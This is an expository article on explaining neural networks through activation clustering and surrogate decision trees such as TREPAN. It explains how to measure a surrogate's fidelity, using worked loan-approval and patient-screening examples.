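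A language model compared paths that differed at one layer and proposed names for the clusters, such as "clear-sky backdrop" and "cloudy backgrounds". The names are mostly sensible, but they describe what the images have in common, which may not be what the network uses. The experiment shows that the method can run at this scale, but Kroeger and Bindschaedler give no faithfulness score for this network, so it doesn't show how well the paths represent the network.

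They also used rare paths to detect images unlike the training data, with an average AUC of 0.97 on each of three data sets. (AUC is the chance that a detector ranks a random example of one kind above a random example of the other, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) But the detector built its paths differently from those that serve as explanations. It reduced each layer's activations to six summary statistics, such as the mean and the maximum, and clustered those with a different algorithm. Its success is therefore weak evidence for the explanatory paths.

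### From correlation to intervention

Since TreeView, researchers have moved from one hidden layer to several and from a small network to a Vision Transformer, and they now measure properties that the TreeView paper didn't. But codes and cluster paths still establish only a correlation, in that inputs in the same region tend to get the same output. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) see it as an advantage of clustering that anyone can test how well the clusters predict a model's behaviour, but they object that clustering doesn't identify the chain of causes that produces an output. Kroeger and Bindschaedler accept this limit and present cluster paths as a complement to causal methods.

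*Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Rumbelow, 2026) divides a language model's activations into regions, assigning each activation to exactly one. Each region forms around an exemplar, a real activation from the data. If a new activation is too far from all existing exemplars, it becomes the exemplar of a new region, so the analyst chooses a distance instead of the number of regions.

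Rumbelow tested whether such regions could detect 500 concepts in short texts, using labelled examples to choose the best region for each concept. The average AUC was 0.937. The best comparable result from a sparse autoencoder, a widely used tool that breaks activations down into sums of learned directions, was 0.911. However, a classifier that used only which words a text contained scored 0.931, so the test may not require much information from inside the model. The regions also depend on the order of the data. When Rumbelow shuffled the data, even the most stable fifth of the regions had an average similarity of only 0.80 to 0.83 with their counterparts, where 1 means they point in the same direction. The average for the least stable fifth was about 0.6.

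In *From Directions to Regions*, Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026) divided the activations of a layer in two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, into as many as 32,000 regions, each with a centre and ten main directions of variation. Some regions corresponded to a single word in different contexts and others to a broad theme, such as films or emotions. The regions overlap, and each activation has a probability of belonging to each one, so an activation near a boundary can belong partly to each side. They tested the regions causally by moving an activation from one region to another and checking whether the output changed as expected.

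To steer a model, Shafran and colleagues replaced an activation **x** with a mixture of itself and the centre **μ** of a chosen region:

$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathbf{x} + \alpha\,\boldsymbol{\mu}$$

The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the activation moves. In most settings, moving the activation this way shifted the model's text towards the intended concept more effectively than sparse-autoencoder features did, typically with scores about twice as high. *Through the LENS* (2026) extends the approach to models that process both images and text.

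These interventions show that moving an activation towards a region can change what the model writes, which clustering alone could not establish. But Shafran and colleagues do not arrange the regions in a tree or derive rules that lead from an input to an output. Their method can therefore identify which regions a model's activations fell into when it gave a particular answer, but not how the model got from those regions to the answer.

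## How is a tree fitted to a network by querying it from outside?

An analyst who can run a network but not see inside it can still grow a decision tree from its inputs and outputs. The simplest method uses only the training examples, and it soon runs short of data. Suppose the bank has 1,000 past applications and each test divides them about evenly. By the sixth level, each test is based on only about 31 applications, so a few unusual applicants can determine where the cut falls. If the tree is grown from true outcomes, the only way to label another applicant is to lend the money and wait to see whether they repay. If the network supplies the labels, the analyst can invent as many applicants as the sixth level needs and label them immediately.

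### TREPAN

Craven and Shavlik designed TREPAN in the mid-1990s to exploit this advantage. The name refers to trepanning, or drilling a hole in the skull, and also stands for "trees parroting networks", as Craven explains in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks* (1996). The algorithm first labels the training examples with the network's outputs. If fewer than a set minimum of these examples reach a node (1,000 in the first experiments), it generates new ones to make up the difference before choosing the node's test.

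An invented input must satisfy every test on the path to the node. In the loan tree, an applicant at the "approve" leaf has an income above 30 and a debt of at most 10. TREPAN therefore draws an income from the training incomes above 30 and a debt from the training debts of at most 10, with some smoothing, and the network labels the invented applicant.

TREPAN's tests can combine several conditions. An *m*-of-*n* test lists *n* conditions and accepts any input that meets at least *m* of them. For example, the test

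```
2 of {income > 50, debt ≤ 10, owns a home}
```

accepts a homeowner with an income of 60, whatever the debt. An ordinary tree needs five separate tests to express the same rule. To build such a test, TREPAN starts with the best single condition and adds others one at a time, either keeping *m* the same or raising it by one, for as long as the classes separate better.

The order of growth matters because the tree has a size limit. TREPAN always expands the node *n* with the highest value of

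$$f(n) = \text{reach}(n) \times (1 - \text{fidelity}(n))$$

Reach is the share of inputs that arrive at the node, and fidelity is the share of those inputs on which the tree agrees with the network. Reach × (1 − fidelity) is therefore the share of all inputs that reach the node and get a different answer from the tree than from the network. If 40% of inputs reach one node and the tree agrees with the network on 95% of them, the product is 0.02. If 10% reach another node and the tree agrees on 60% of them, the product is 0.04, so TREPAN expands the second node first.

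Craven later compared this rule with growing the tree one complete level at a time and found that trees of the same size had nearly the same fidelity on all six tasks. The rule's main benefit was that an analyst could stop growing the tree at any number of nodes.

A node becomes a leaf when the network gives almost everything that reaches it the same label. TREPAN keeps drawing inputs until it either finds an exception or has seen enough to rule out more than a small share of exceptions. Craven derives how many inputs without an exception are enough:

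$$m = \frac{z^2 (1 - \varepsilon)}{\varepsilon}$$

In this formula, ε is the share of exceptions the analyst will tolerate, and *z* is a number from the normal distribution that depends on the required confidence. For 95% confidence and ε = 0.05, *z* is 1.645 and *m* is about 52.

Growth also stops when the tree reaches a set number of internal nodes, the ones that contain tests. Craven and Shavlik set this limit at 15, the number in a complete tree of depth four. The limit is meant to keep the tree readable, though they acknowledge that describing some networks faithfully may require a very large tree.

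### What the first trees achieved

Craven and Shavlik tried TREPAN on four tasks: diagnosing heart disease, recognising promoters (stretches of DNA that help to switch genes on), recognising the parts of DNA that code for proteins, and predicting US Congress members' parties from their votes. For comparison, they used C4.5, a standard algorithm, to grow trees on the true labels.

| Task | Accuracy of network | Accuracy of C4.5 tree | Accuracy of TREPAN tree | Fidelity of TREPAN tree | Internal nodes, C4.5 | Internal nodes, TREPAN |
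|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 17.5 | 11.8 |
| Promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 11.2 | 9.2 |
| Protein coding | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 155.0 | 10.0 |
| Voting | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 20.1 | 11.2 |

The TREPAN trees were more accurate than the C4.5 trees on every task, and the difference was statistically significant on all but promoters. They also had fewer nodes, although node counts understate the complexity of TREPAN trees because one *m*-of-*n* test can contain many conditions. On protein coding, the ten nodes of the TREPAN tree contained 36 conditions on average, still far fewer than the 155 in the C4.5 tree.

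The promoter result is weaker than its fidelity of 85.7% may suggest. This task has two classes, so whenever the tree and the network disagree, exactly one of them is right. The percentages in the table imply that the tree was right and the network wrong on about 5.7% of all test examples. Since the network was wrong on 9.4%, the tree reproduced about two-fifths of its mistakes. For heart disease, the same calculation gives about nine-tenths. An engineer who used the promoter tree to look for the network's errors would miss most of them.

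Craven's explanation is that the promoter networks give weight to many of the 57 positions in the DNA sequence, which a small tree cannot express. In the thesis, Craven raised the minimum sample to 10,000 and the size limit to 31 internal nodes. Promoter fidelity rose to 89.1%, but the average number of conditions in the tree rose from about 24 to about 106.

### Inputs that never occur

TREPAN draws each attribute separately, which produces unrealistic examples when attributes depend on one another. Suppose half of the bank's applicants earn about 20 and owe about 5, and the other half earn about 80 and owe about 40. If TREPAN draws income and debt independently, half of its invented applicants will either earn 20 and owe 40 or earn 80 and owe 5. No real applicants are like this, so the network had none in its training data and its outputs for them are largely accidental. Yet these invented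 applicants count as much as any others when TREPAN chooses its cuts.

Suppose the network approves people who earn 20 and owe 5 but would refuse anyone who earned 20 and owed 40. The algorithm will add a test on debt to the low-income branch, even though every real applicant in that branch owes about 5. A tree limited to 15 tests then has one fewer to distinguish between real applicants.

TREPAN's partial remedy is to re-estimate the distributions from the training examples that reach a node if those examples differ significantly from the ones higher up. This would solve the problem in the bank example, because debts of 40 disappear once the tree has separated low incomes from high ones. But in Craven's experiments, re-estimating made almost no difference to fidelity on any of the six tasks.

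Craven also removed the invented inputs to measure their effect. Without them, fidelity was clearly worse on three tasks and about the same on two. On the sixth, diagnosing faults in telephone lines, fidelity rose from 89.3% to over 95%. Craven attributes the rise to the many known dependencies among the attributes in the telephone data, which TREPAN's sampling ignored. Drawing every attribute uniformly from its whole range gave even lower fidelity on that task than TREPAN's own sampling, and it also lowered fidelity on two others.

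The right distribution depends on what the analyst wants to know. A bank that wants to understand how its network handles actual customers needs invented applicants who resemble them. Craven notes that uniform sampling is reasonable for someone who wants the tree to be equally faithful everywhere. An engineer looking for strange behaviour on unusual inputs might also choose it. Analysts can sometimes avoid inventing inputs, because real examples without known outcomes are often plentiful and the network can label them. A simulator, if one exists, can also supply realistic inputs.

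### Converging on a tree

*Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (Bastani, Kim and Bastani, 2017) describes a similar algorithm with a better model of the inputs and a mathematical guarantee. The algorithm fits a Gaussian mixture to the training data, which represents the data as overlapping bell-shaped clouds. Attributes are independent within each cloud, but several clouds together can represent a dependency. In the bank example, one cloud would cover low incomes with low debts and another high incomes with high debts, so the impossible combinations would be rare.

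The algorithm also draws inputs efficiently deep in the tree. Each test compares one attribute with a threshold, so the path to a leaf reduces to a box, with a lower limit *s<sub>i</sub>* and an upper limit *t<sub>i</sub>* for each attribute *i*. To draw an input from the box, the algorithm first picks a cloud *j* with probability proportional to

$$\phi_j \prod_i \big[F_{ji}(t_i) - F_{ji}(s_i)\big]$$

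Here *φ<sub>j</sub>* is the cloud's share of the mixture, and *F<sub>ji</sub>*(*v*) is the fraction of the cloud with a value of at most *v* on attribute *i*. The product is the fraction of the cloud inside the box. The algorithm then draws each attribute from that cloud's bell curve, cut off at the sides of the box, so every sampled point lands in the leaf.

Breiman and Shang's born-again trees, from 1996, also learn from invented inputs, but their algorithm draws from the whole distribution and throws away whatever does not reach the node. If one input in a thousand reaches a node, it needs about a thousand draws for each one it can use, so it runs short of data at depth much as ordinary tree growing does. (*Born-Again Tree Ensembles* (2020) uses the same name for a different goal, finding the smallest single tree that can replace a whole ensemble.)

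To choose a cut, Bastani and colleagues weight the Gini impurity of a region by its reach. For a black box *f* and a region *C*,

$$H(f, C) = \Big(1 - \sum_y \Pr[f(x) = y \mid C]^2\Big) \cdot \Pr[C]$$

A cut at threshold *t* on attribute *i* divides a leaf's region *C* into *C*<sub>low</sub>, where the attribute is at most *t*, and *C*<sub>high</sub>, where it is above *t*. The gain is the drop in weighted impurity:

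$$G(i,t) = H(f, C) - \big[H(f, C_{\text{low}}) + H(f, C_{\text{high}})\big]$$

Suppose half of all applicants reach a leaf and the network approves 60% of those who do. The leaf's weighted impurity is 0.48 × 0.5 = 0.24. If a cut divides the leaf into two equal parts with approval rates of 90% and 30%, their weighted impurities are 0.045 and 0.105, so the gain is 0.24 − 0.045 − 0.105 = 0.09. The algorithm compares the best available cut in every leaf and makes the one with the highest gain. TREPAN's rule instead favours leaves with many errors, even if no single test would reduce them.

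With unlimited queries, the algorithm would know every gain exactly, and it would grow what Bastani and colleagues call the exact greedy tree, *T*\*. They prove that the extracted tree *T* converges to *T*\*. However small the analyst makes ε and δ, some number of samples per cut is enough to ensure that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$\Pr[T(x) = T^*(x)] \ge 1 - \varepsilon$$

The proof assumes that the input distribution is smooth and bounded, that no two cuts tie for the best, and that the trees are complete to a given depth.

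The theorem guarantees agreement with *T*\*, but not with the network. If incomes and debts are spread evenly between 0 and 100 and the network approves everyone whose income exceeds their debt, a tree with one cut can match it on at most 75% of applicants. More queries cannot raise that limit, because the remaining errors come from having only one cut. The theorem also does not specify how many samples are enough, and its guarantee is for inputs drawn from the fitted mixture, which may differ from real ones.

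*T*\* may not be the most faithful tree of its size, because greedy growth can choose poor splits even with perfect information. Vidal and Ferry point out that solvers for optimal trees could use a black box's outputs as labels. This would remove the loss of fidelity caused by greedy growth, but the limit on size would remain.

Convergence is useful in practice because repeated runs should produce similar trees. Bastani and colleagues tested this on a random forest that predicts diabetes risk. They extracted ten trees with their algorithm and ten with the born-again trees method, then measured the share of nodes in the same position that had exactly the same attribute and threshold. With 2,000 samples per cut, the average share was 0.52 for their algorithm and 0.22 for born-again trees. With 20,000, it was 0.67 and 0.25. Even in the best case, about a third of the nodes differed between runs,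 so an analyst who extracts one tree should be cautious about drawing conclusions from a particular threshold.

Fitting a stable tree can require a great many queries. *Approximation Trees* (2018) imitates random forests with up to 10,000, 100,000 or 1,000,000 invented inputs per node. Raising the cap made the trees significantly more stable, but finding the best split could still take a very large number of inputs. *Knowledge Distillation Decision Tree for Unravelling Black-box Machine Learning Models* (2022) proposes reporting the uncertainty at each node by estimating how likely each attribute is to be chosen for the test and how much the threshold varies for a given attribute. A loan officer could then see that the first test is almost always on income but that its threshold might be anywhere from 28 to 35.

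### Fidelity and the user study

Bastani and colleagues compared their trees with those from CART, a standard tree algorithm, which they ran on the training examples as labelled by the black box. Their trees were more faithful in all 12 comparisons, but often only slightly. They measured most classification results with the F<sub>1</sub> score, which runs from 0 to 1 and balances missed positives against false ones. For a neural network on breast-cancer data, their tree scored 0.956 and CART's scored 0.949. The largest gap in classification, 0.900 against 0.818, was for a random forest on prostate-cancer data. That data set has only 97 examples, so invented inputs should help most there.

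Their trees also beat born-again trees at every size they tried, on both the diabetes forest and a controller that balances a pole on a moving cart. They beat rule lists, which apply the first matching rule in a sequence, on both problems. They beat decision sets, which are unordered collections of rules, only on the controller, because the decision-set software could not handle the 384 attributes in the diabetes data. The comparison with rules on the controller is not quite even, because the researchers had to divide continuous attributes into ranges for both kinds of rule. This turned four attributes into 28, which Bastani and colleagues suspect made the rules more likely to overfit.

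They then asked 46 graduate students with a background in machine learning to answer questions about the extracted models. For diabetes, the students saw a tree with 31 nodes (15 tests and 16 leaves) and a rule list. They answered more accurately with the tree, although it was much larger (*p* = 0.02). The difference was clearest on a question about which parts of the model applied to a particular group of patients, which 91% answered correctly with the tree and 65% with the rule list. A reader of a rule list has to remember that each rule applies only if all the earlier ones fail. For the controller, the difference between a 15-node tree and a decision set was not statistically significant.

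The study shows that technically trained people can read a tree of this size. Most questions asked what the tree would predict or which patients a change would affect, so correct answers don't show that the students understood the forest. But Bastani and colleagues checked four of the five diabetes questions against the forest. The answers from the tree were right for all four, and the answers from the rule list were right for three.

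The most persuasive evidence that the tree was useful came from a physician who examined it. Among patients over 50 with high cholesterol, the tree classed those with any of several unrelated diagnoses, such as a fungal nail infection, as low risk. The physician suggested that these patients had seen a doctor recently and had perhaps received advice that lowered their risk. The data supported this, since patients in this group with no previous visit had a higher risk than those with one. The forest had the same pattern, but a ranking of attributes by overall influence would have missed it, because none of the attributes involved was in the forest's top 40. The tree showed something important about how the forest worked even though the forest predicted the true outcomes poorly, with an F<sub>1</sub> score of 0.24.

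Small trees can also expose simple mistakes. Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpretability via Model Extraction*, trained forests to predict whether breast cancer would return within 24 months, but deliberately included the time to recurrence as an input. They extracted ten trees with seven nodes each. That input appeared in all ten trees and was the first test in six.

### Trees that imitate controllers

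A controller, or policy, chooses an action in each state of a system, and its choice affects which state comes next. Craven applied TREPAN to a network that decides whether a lift should stop at a floor. The tree had four internal nodes and made the same decision as the network in about 90% of states. Most disagreements occurred where the network rated stopping and continuing almost equally, so they were probably fairly harmless.

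A small difference in fidelity can lead to a large difference in behaviour. In the 2017 experiments on balancing a pole, the tree from Bastani and colleagues' algorithm matched the controller in 86.8% of states, and the CART tree matched it in 83.8%. When the trees were used as controllers, the first earned a reward of 190.0, close to the original controller's 200, while the second earned only 35.6. This can happen because a wrong move can put the pole in a position where the tree makes more wrong moves.

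Researchers still use the approach for neural controllers. In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026) trained a network to prevent overloads in a simulated power grid by switching connections. They collected states by running the network in the simulator, which avoids impossible inputs, and kept only those in which at least one line was above 85% of its limit. A tree with 100 leaves picked the network's top choice among 219 actions in 78.3% of test states, and one of its top three in 99.9%.

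These figures are less impressive given the tree's structure. One leaf covers 89.6% of the samples and always gives the same action. If the test states are divided in the same way, the other leaves account for at most 10.4 of the 78.3 percentage points of agreement. A rule that always chose this action would therefore match the network in at least about 68% of states, and the tree improves on that by at most about ten points.

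The tree also controlled the grid better than the network did, keeping it running for the full three weeks in 59 of 100 simulations, compared with 37 for the network. Dmitruka and Freivalds found that the tree relied mainly on how the grid was connected, while the network relied mainly on how heavily the lines were loaded. A grid operator could reasonably prefer the tree, but it would be a misleading guide to what the network responds to.

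Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, extracted much larger trees for a different purpose. Their networks control a team of drones that search a grid for targets and message one another. For a team of five, they grew a tree for each drone from 100,000 recorded decisions. At a depth of 15, a tree had about 1,800 internal nodes and a fidelity of 97.9%. Increasing the depth to 20 raised fidelity to only 98.3% and required about 4,200 nodes, while reducing the depth to 10 lowered fidelity to 91.2%.

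The trees are meant for a model checker, a program that works through the possible states of a system and calculates the probability of an event. Using the trees and a simplified model of how the other drones behave, the model checker calculated a 0.3% chance of a collision, below the limit of 1%. Farooq and Iqbal prove that the networks' collision probability is at most the trees' probability plus the number of steps times the rate of disagreement. With 200 steps and 2.1% disagreement, this upper bound is about 4.2, which is useless because a probability cannot exceed 1. Fidelity alone therefore does not show that the networks meet the 1% limit, so Farooq and Iqbal also simulated the networks directly and found collisions in 0.2% of runs. The trees were a less reliable guide to the networks' success, with a 43.8% chance of capturing all the targets compared with 48.2% for the networks. Most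 disagreements occurred where drones were crowded together, but only 7% occurred when a collision was close.

A tree of this size probably doesn't explain much to a person. Someone who spent ten seconds on each of its 1,800 tests would need five hours to read it once, and would still have to work out how the tests combine. Bastani and colleagues' study used trees with at most 15 tests, so it provides no evidence that people can use one more than a hundred times larger. Some of the attributes are also message codes that the drones learned to send, and a test on such a code is as hard to interpret as a test on a hidden activation.

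A person can still use parts of the tree. Each decision follows a path of at most 15 tests, and repeated tests on the same attribute reduce to a single range. Farooq and Iqbal describe the full trees as "verifiable artifacts" and suggest that auditors extract subtrees of 8 to 15 nodes that lead to collision-prone leaves. An engineer could use such a subtree to see when a drone is likely to make a dangerous move, but it leaves out nearly everything else the drone does. They did not test whether engineers find these subtrees useful.

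## What exactly does a fidelity score measure?

Researchers compute fidelity in several ways. In their tree-extraction experiments, Bastani and colleagues used the share of matching outputs for some tasks, the F<sub>1</sub> score for others and the mean squared error for the rest. Different measures can rank the same two trees differently, and all of them depend on the inputs chosen for the test.

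### Matching labels

The simplest measure is the agreement rate. For a network *f*, a tree *T* and *n* test inputs, it is

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\big[T(x_i) = f(x_i)\big]$$

The term in the sum is 1 if the two labels are the same and 0 if they differ. In the earlier example, the loan tree matched the bank's network on 184 of 200 new applications, or 92%. Suppose the network approved 80 of the 200 and refused 120, and the matches were spread over the leaves like this:

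| Leaf | Tree's label | Applications | Network agrees | Leaf fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income ≤ 30 | refuse | 94 | 92 | 98% |
| Income > 30, debt ≤ 10 | approve | 76 | 70 | 92% |
| Income > 30, debt > 10 | refuse | 30 | 22 | 73% |

The last column gives the fidelity at each leaf, which State and colleagues define as the estimated probability that the black box makes the same prediction as the leaf:

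$$\text{fidelity}(\ell) = \Pr\big[f(x) = y_\ell \mid x \text{ reaches } \ell\big]$$

Here *y*<sub>ℓ</sub> is the label of leaf ℓ. The overall rate is the average of the leaf fidelities, weighted by each leaf's reach. For an applicant with an income of 60 and a debt of 40, the leaf's fidelity of 73% is more relevant than the overall 92%, although it is estimated from only 30 applications. Estimates from the examples used to grow the tree are usually too high, because the algorithm chose its cuts to make the leaves uniform on those examples.

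The F<sub>1</sub> score singles out one label as "positive". If that label is "approve", the tree has 70 true positives (TP), 6 false positives (FP) that only the tree approves, and 10 false negatives (FN) that only the network approves:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN} = \frac{140}{156} \approx 0.90$$

The 114 applications that both models refuse do not appear in the formula.

### Matching scores

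Many networks output a number, such as a price or the probability of repayment. For these, the mean squared error (MSE) averages the squared gap between the surrogate's number and the network's. The MSE is in squared units, so it means little unless the reader knows the scale of the output. For a forest that predicts cars' fuel economy, Bastani and colleagues' tree had an MSE of 2.29, and the square root of this gives a typical gap of about 1.5 miles per gallon. Their tree for a forest that predicts students' grades had a lower MSE, 0.40, but this does not mean it is more faithful, because grades and miles per gallon are on different scales.

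R² removes the units by comparing the squared gaps with the spread of the network's own outputs:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \big(f(x_i) - T(x_i)\big)^2}{\sum_i \big(f(x_i) - \bar{f}\,\big)^2}$$

Here $\bar{f}$ is the network's average output. A perfect surrogate scores 1. A negative value means the surrogate does worse than a constant prediction (Bouyahia and Kalogeratos, 2026, *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*).

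A surrogate can match a network's labels well but its scores badly, or the reverse. Suppose the network approves anyone whose predicted probability of repayment is above 0.5, and two trees imitate it on four applicants.

| | Network | Tree A | Tree B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant 1 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Applicant 2 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Applicant 3 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Applicant 4 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
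| **Agreement** | | 100% | 50% |
| **MSE** | | 0.045 | 0.011 |
| **R²** | | 0.47 | 0.87 |

Tree A gets every decision right but does not show the difference between a safe applicant and a borderline one. Tree B closely matches the probabilities but gets both borderline decisions wrong. A loan officer who has to explain refusals needs tree A, and an analyst who sets interest rates by risk needs tree B.

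Even "R²" does not always refer to the same formula. The R package iml, according to the iml package documentation's *Decision tree surrogate model*, uses the variance of the differences instead of their squared size, which ignores any constant offset. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, use the squared correlation, which ignores both offset and scale. Say a network outputs 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and a surrogate outputs exactly half of each. The squared correlation is 1, iml's version is 0.75 and the standard R² is −0.5. With a threshold of 0.5, this surrogate would refuse all four applicants. (For their purposes the squared correlation is reasonable, because they want to know whether one model's scores predict another's after rescaling.)

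### When one answer dominates

Suppose a network screens 1,000 patients and labels 950 of them healthy. A tree with a single leaf that labels every patient healthy has an agreement rate of 95%, but explains nothing about how the network identifies the other 50. A second tree labels all 50 of those patients ill, along with 60 whom the network labels healthy. The second tree is much more informative, but its agreement rate is only 94%.

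The F<sub>1</sub> score corrects this if "ill" is the positive label, because the one-leaf tree then scores 0 and the second tree scores 0.63. If "healthy" is the positive label, the one-leaf tree again scores higher, 0.974 to 0.967. An F<sub>1</sub> score is therefore hard to interpret unless the researchers state which label they treated as positive.

Cohen's kappa avoids this choice by subtracting the agreement expected by chance:

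$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}, \qquad p_e = \sum_k p_k\, q_k$$

Here *p<sub>o</sub>* is the observed agreement rate, and *p<sub>k</sub>* and *q<sub>k</sub>* are the shares of inputs that the network and the tree label *k*. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected if the two models assigned labels independently. For the one-leaf tree, *p<sub>e</sub>* is 0.95, the same as *p<sub>o</sub>*, so kappa is 0. For the second tree, *p<sub>e</sub>* is 0.95 × 0.89 + 0.05 × 0.11 = 0.851, so kappa is (0.94 − 0.851)/0.149, or about 0.60. *Model family selection for classification using Neural Decision Trees* (2020) uses kappa this way to measure how far a neural model has moved from the decision tree it started from.

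Kappa still depends on how common each label is, as *Robust performance metrics for imbalanced classification problems* (2024) points out. Suppose a tree matches the network on 90% of the patients the network calls ill and 90% of those it calls healthy. If the network calls half of all patients ill, kappa is 0.80. If it calls 5% ill, kappa is 0.43, although the tree reproduces each label just as well as before. Reporting fidelity separately for each class avoids this problem. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a review of 362 publications on evaluating explanations, lists this as an option for unbalanced data.

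### Why two accuracies do not give the fidelity

Researchers sometimes give the accuracies of a network and its surrogate and leave readers to infer that the two behave alike. Thiagarajan and colleagues did this for TreeView, reporting 96% for the network and 94% for the surrogate. If both figures come from the same test set, they only loosely limit how often the two models agree.

In every 100 patches, the network gets 4 wrong and the surrogate gets 6 wrong. If they err on different patches, they disagree on all 10 and agree on 90. If the surrogate makes all 4 of the network's errors, with the same wrong labels, and 2 more of its own, they agree on 98. For accuracies *p* and *q* that add up to at least 1,

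$$p + q - 1 \;\le\; \text{agreement} \;\le\; 1 - |p - q|$$

*Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) gives the same limits for how often two decision makers are both right or both wrong. TreeView's fidelity could therefore be anywhere from 90% to 98%. The surrogate would reproduce all of the network's mistakes at 98% and none of them at 90%, where it would be useless for studying those mistakes.

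Two classifiers with these accuracies would agree at a rate near the bottom of this range even if their errors were independent. Both would be right on 0.96 × 0.94, or 90.2%, of patches, and they would occasionally give the same wrong label. So an agreement rate of 90% or 91% would be no evidence that the surrogate had learned anything from the network beyond the right answers.

The same problem arises when engineers compress a language model by storing its weights less precisely. Rababah, Qamar and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Illusion of Equivalency* that if the original and compressed models each answer 60% of questions correctly, they could both be right on anywhere from 20% to 60% of the questions.

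In TREPAN's promoter experiment, the network and the tree had similar accuracies (90.6% and 87.6%) but low agreement. They could have agreed on as many as 97% of the examples, but Craven and Shavlik measured only 85.7%, so the tree matched the true labels more often than it matched the network.

To separate shared mistakes from shared success, Geirhos and colleagues apply kappa to whether each answer is right or wrong, instead of to the labels. They call the result error consistency. For the promoter task, chance agreement is

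$$0.906 \times 0.876 + 0.094 \times 0.124 \approx 0.805$$

The promoter tree's error consistency is therefore (0.857 − 0.805)/(1 − 0.805), or about 0.27. The same calculation gives 0.79 for TREPAN's heart-disease tree. The two trees' fidelity scores are closer together, at 85.7% and 94.1%.

*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) notes that this measure is undefined when both models are perfect and cannot be high when their accuracies are very different. With TreeView's accuracies, it could not exceed 0.79 even if the surrogate copied every mistake the network made.

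High fidelity also doesn't guarantee high accuracy. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) trained a network to predict medical insurance costs and fitted a linear model to its outputs. This linear surrogate matched the network with an R² of 0.92, but its R² against the actual costs was only 0.67, compared with 0.87 for the network and 0.78 for a linear model fitted directly to the costs. The directly fitted model was therefore the better simple model for predicting costs, although the surrogate described the network's outputs well.

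Work on knowledge distillation, in which a small student network learns from the outputs of a larger teacher, also suggests that higher fidelity does not always mean higher accuracy. In one experiment in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021), adding synthetic images to the training data made the student match the teacher more often but lowered the student's accuracy. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found only a weak correlation between how closely students matched their teachers and how well they performed.

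### The same tree on different inputs

A fidelity score is an average over a set of inputs, so a different set can give a very different score. In the earlier example, the network approves anyone whose income exceeds their debt, and the tree has one test, which approves anyone whose income is above 50. The bank's customers have incomes spread evenly from 0 to 100 and debts spread evenly from 40 to 60.

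| Test inputs | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Customers not used to grow the tree | 95% |
| Synthetic applicants, with incomes and debts both spread evenly from 0 to 100 | 75% |
| Customers whose income is within 5 of their debt | 62.5% |
| Later customers, with debts spread evenly from 70 to 90 | 70% |

The tree does well on current customers because their debts are all close to 50, so comparing income with 50 is nearly the same as comparing it with debt. Its mistakes are mostly near the network's decision boundary, where a small change in income or debt would change the decision. This is often the region an applicant cares about most. When debts rise, the tree still compares income with 50, even though the network's boundary for a typical customer has moved.

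Researchers can report more than one fidelity score. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (2025), which studies how to copy a model by querying it, reports one for evenly spread inputs and one for test data.

Testing a local surrogate requires inputs close to the one it explains. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) draws 50,000 synthetic inputs within a fixed radius of the original input and measures the gap between the surrogate's probabilities and those of the model it explains. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos compute R² on altered copies of each input, then average over a data set. Such scores depend on how far the test inputs differ from the original, so a local R² of 0.9 is not comparable with a global one.

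Eshbaugh tested the effect of a shift on real data by training a network on California house prices, using only homes in the middle 80% of the income range, and fitting a linear surrogate to it. R² between the two was about 0.65 in that range and 0.29 for the lowest-income tenth. For the highest-income tenth it was again about 0.65, but the network's predictions were so much worse there that the surrogate was more accurate. The fidelity score did not reflect this because it is calculated without the true prices.

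*Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations* (2020) compares fidelity on training data with fidelity on real data from a different distribution. On the second kind of data, fidelity was 21% to 23% lower for MUSE, which relies entirely on the training data; 13% to 19% lower for the local methods LIME and SHAP; and at most 7% lower for ROPE, the method the paper proposes. But the versions of ROPE that use one simple model for the whole black box had lower fidelity than the other methods, so an explanation whose fidelity drops only a little is not necessarily the most faithful one available.

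### Three figures for a tree built on activations

A surrogate like TreeView's can fail in the forests that predict the cluster labels or in the tree that turns those labels into a class. For an input *x*, *c*(*x*) denotes the clusters that the network's activations fall into, and *ĉ*(*x*) denotes the clusters that the forests predict.

| Quantity | Definition |
|---|---|
| Tree fidelity | Pr[*T*(*c*(*x*)) = *f*(*x*)] |
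| Predictor accuracy | Pr[*ĉ*(*x*) = *c*(*x*)] |
| End-to-end fidelity | Pr[*T*(*ĉ*(*x*)) = *f*(*x*)] |

Tree fidelity is low if the clusters discard information that the network uses, or if the tree is too small. Predictor accuracy is low if the forests cannot recover the clusters from the input attributes. End-to-end fidelity reflects both kinds of failure.

Suppose that on 1,000 test inputs the tree's fidelity is 97% with the actual cluster labels, and the forests predict every label correctly for 920 inputs. On those 920, the tree gives the same output with predicted labels as with actual ones. On the other 80, wrong labels could break a match with the network or create one, so the end-to-end fidelity must be between 89% and 100%. If they break 60 matches, create 5 and make no difference on 15 inputs, the end-to-end fidelity is 91.5%.

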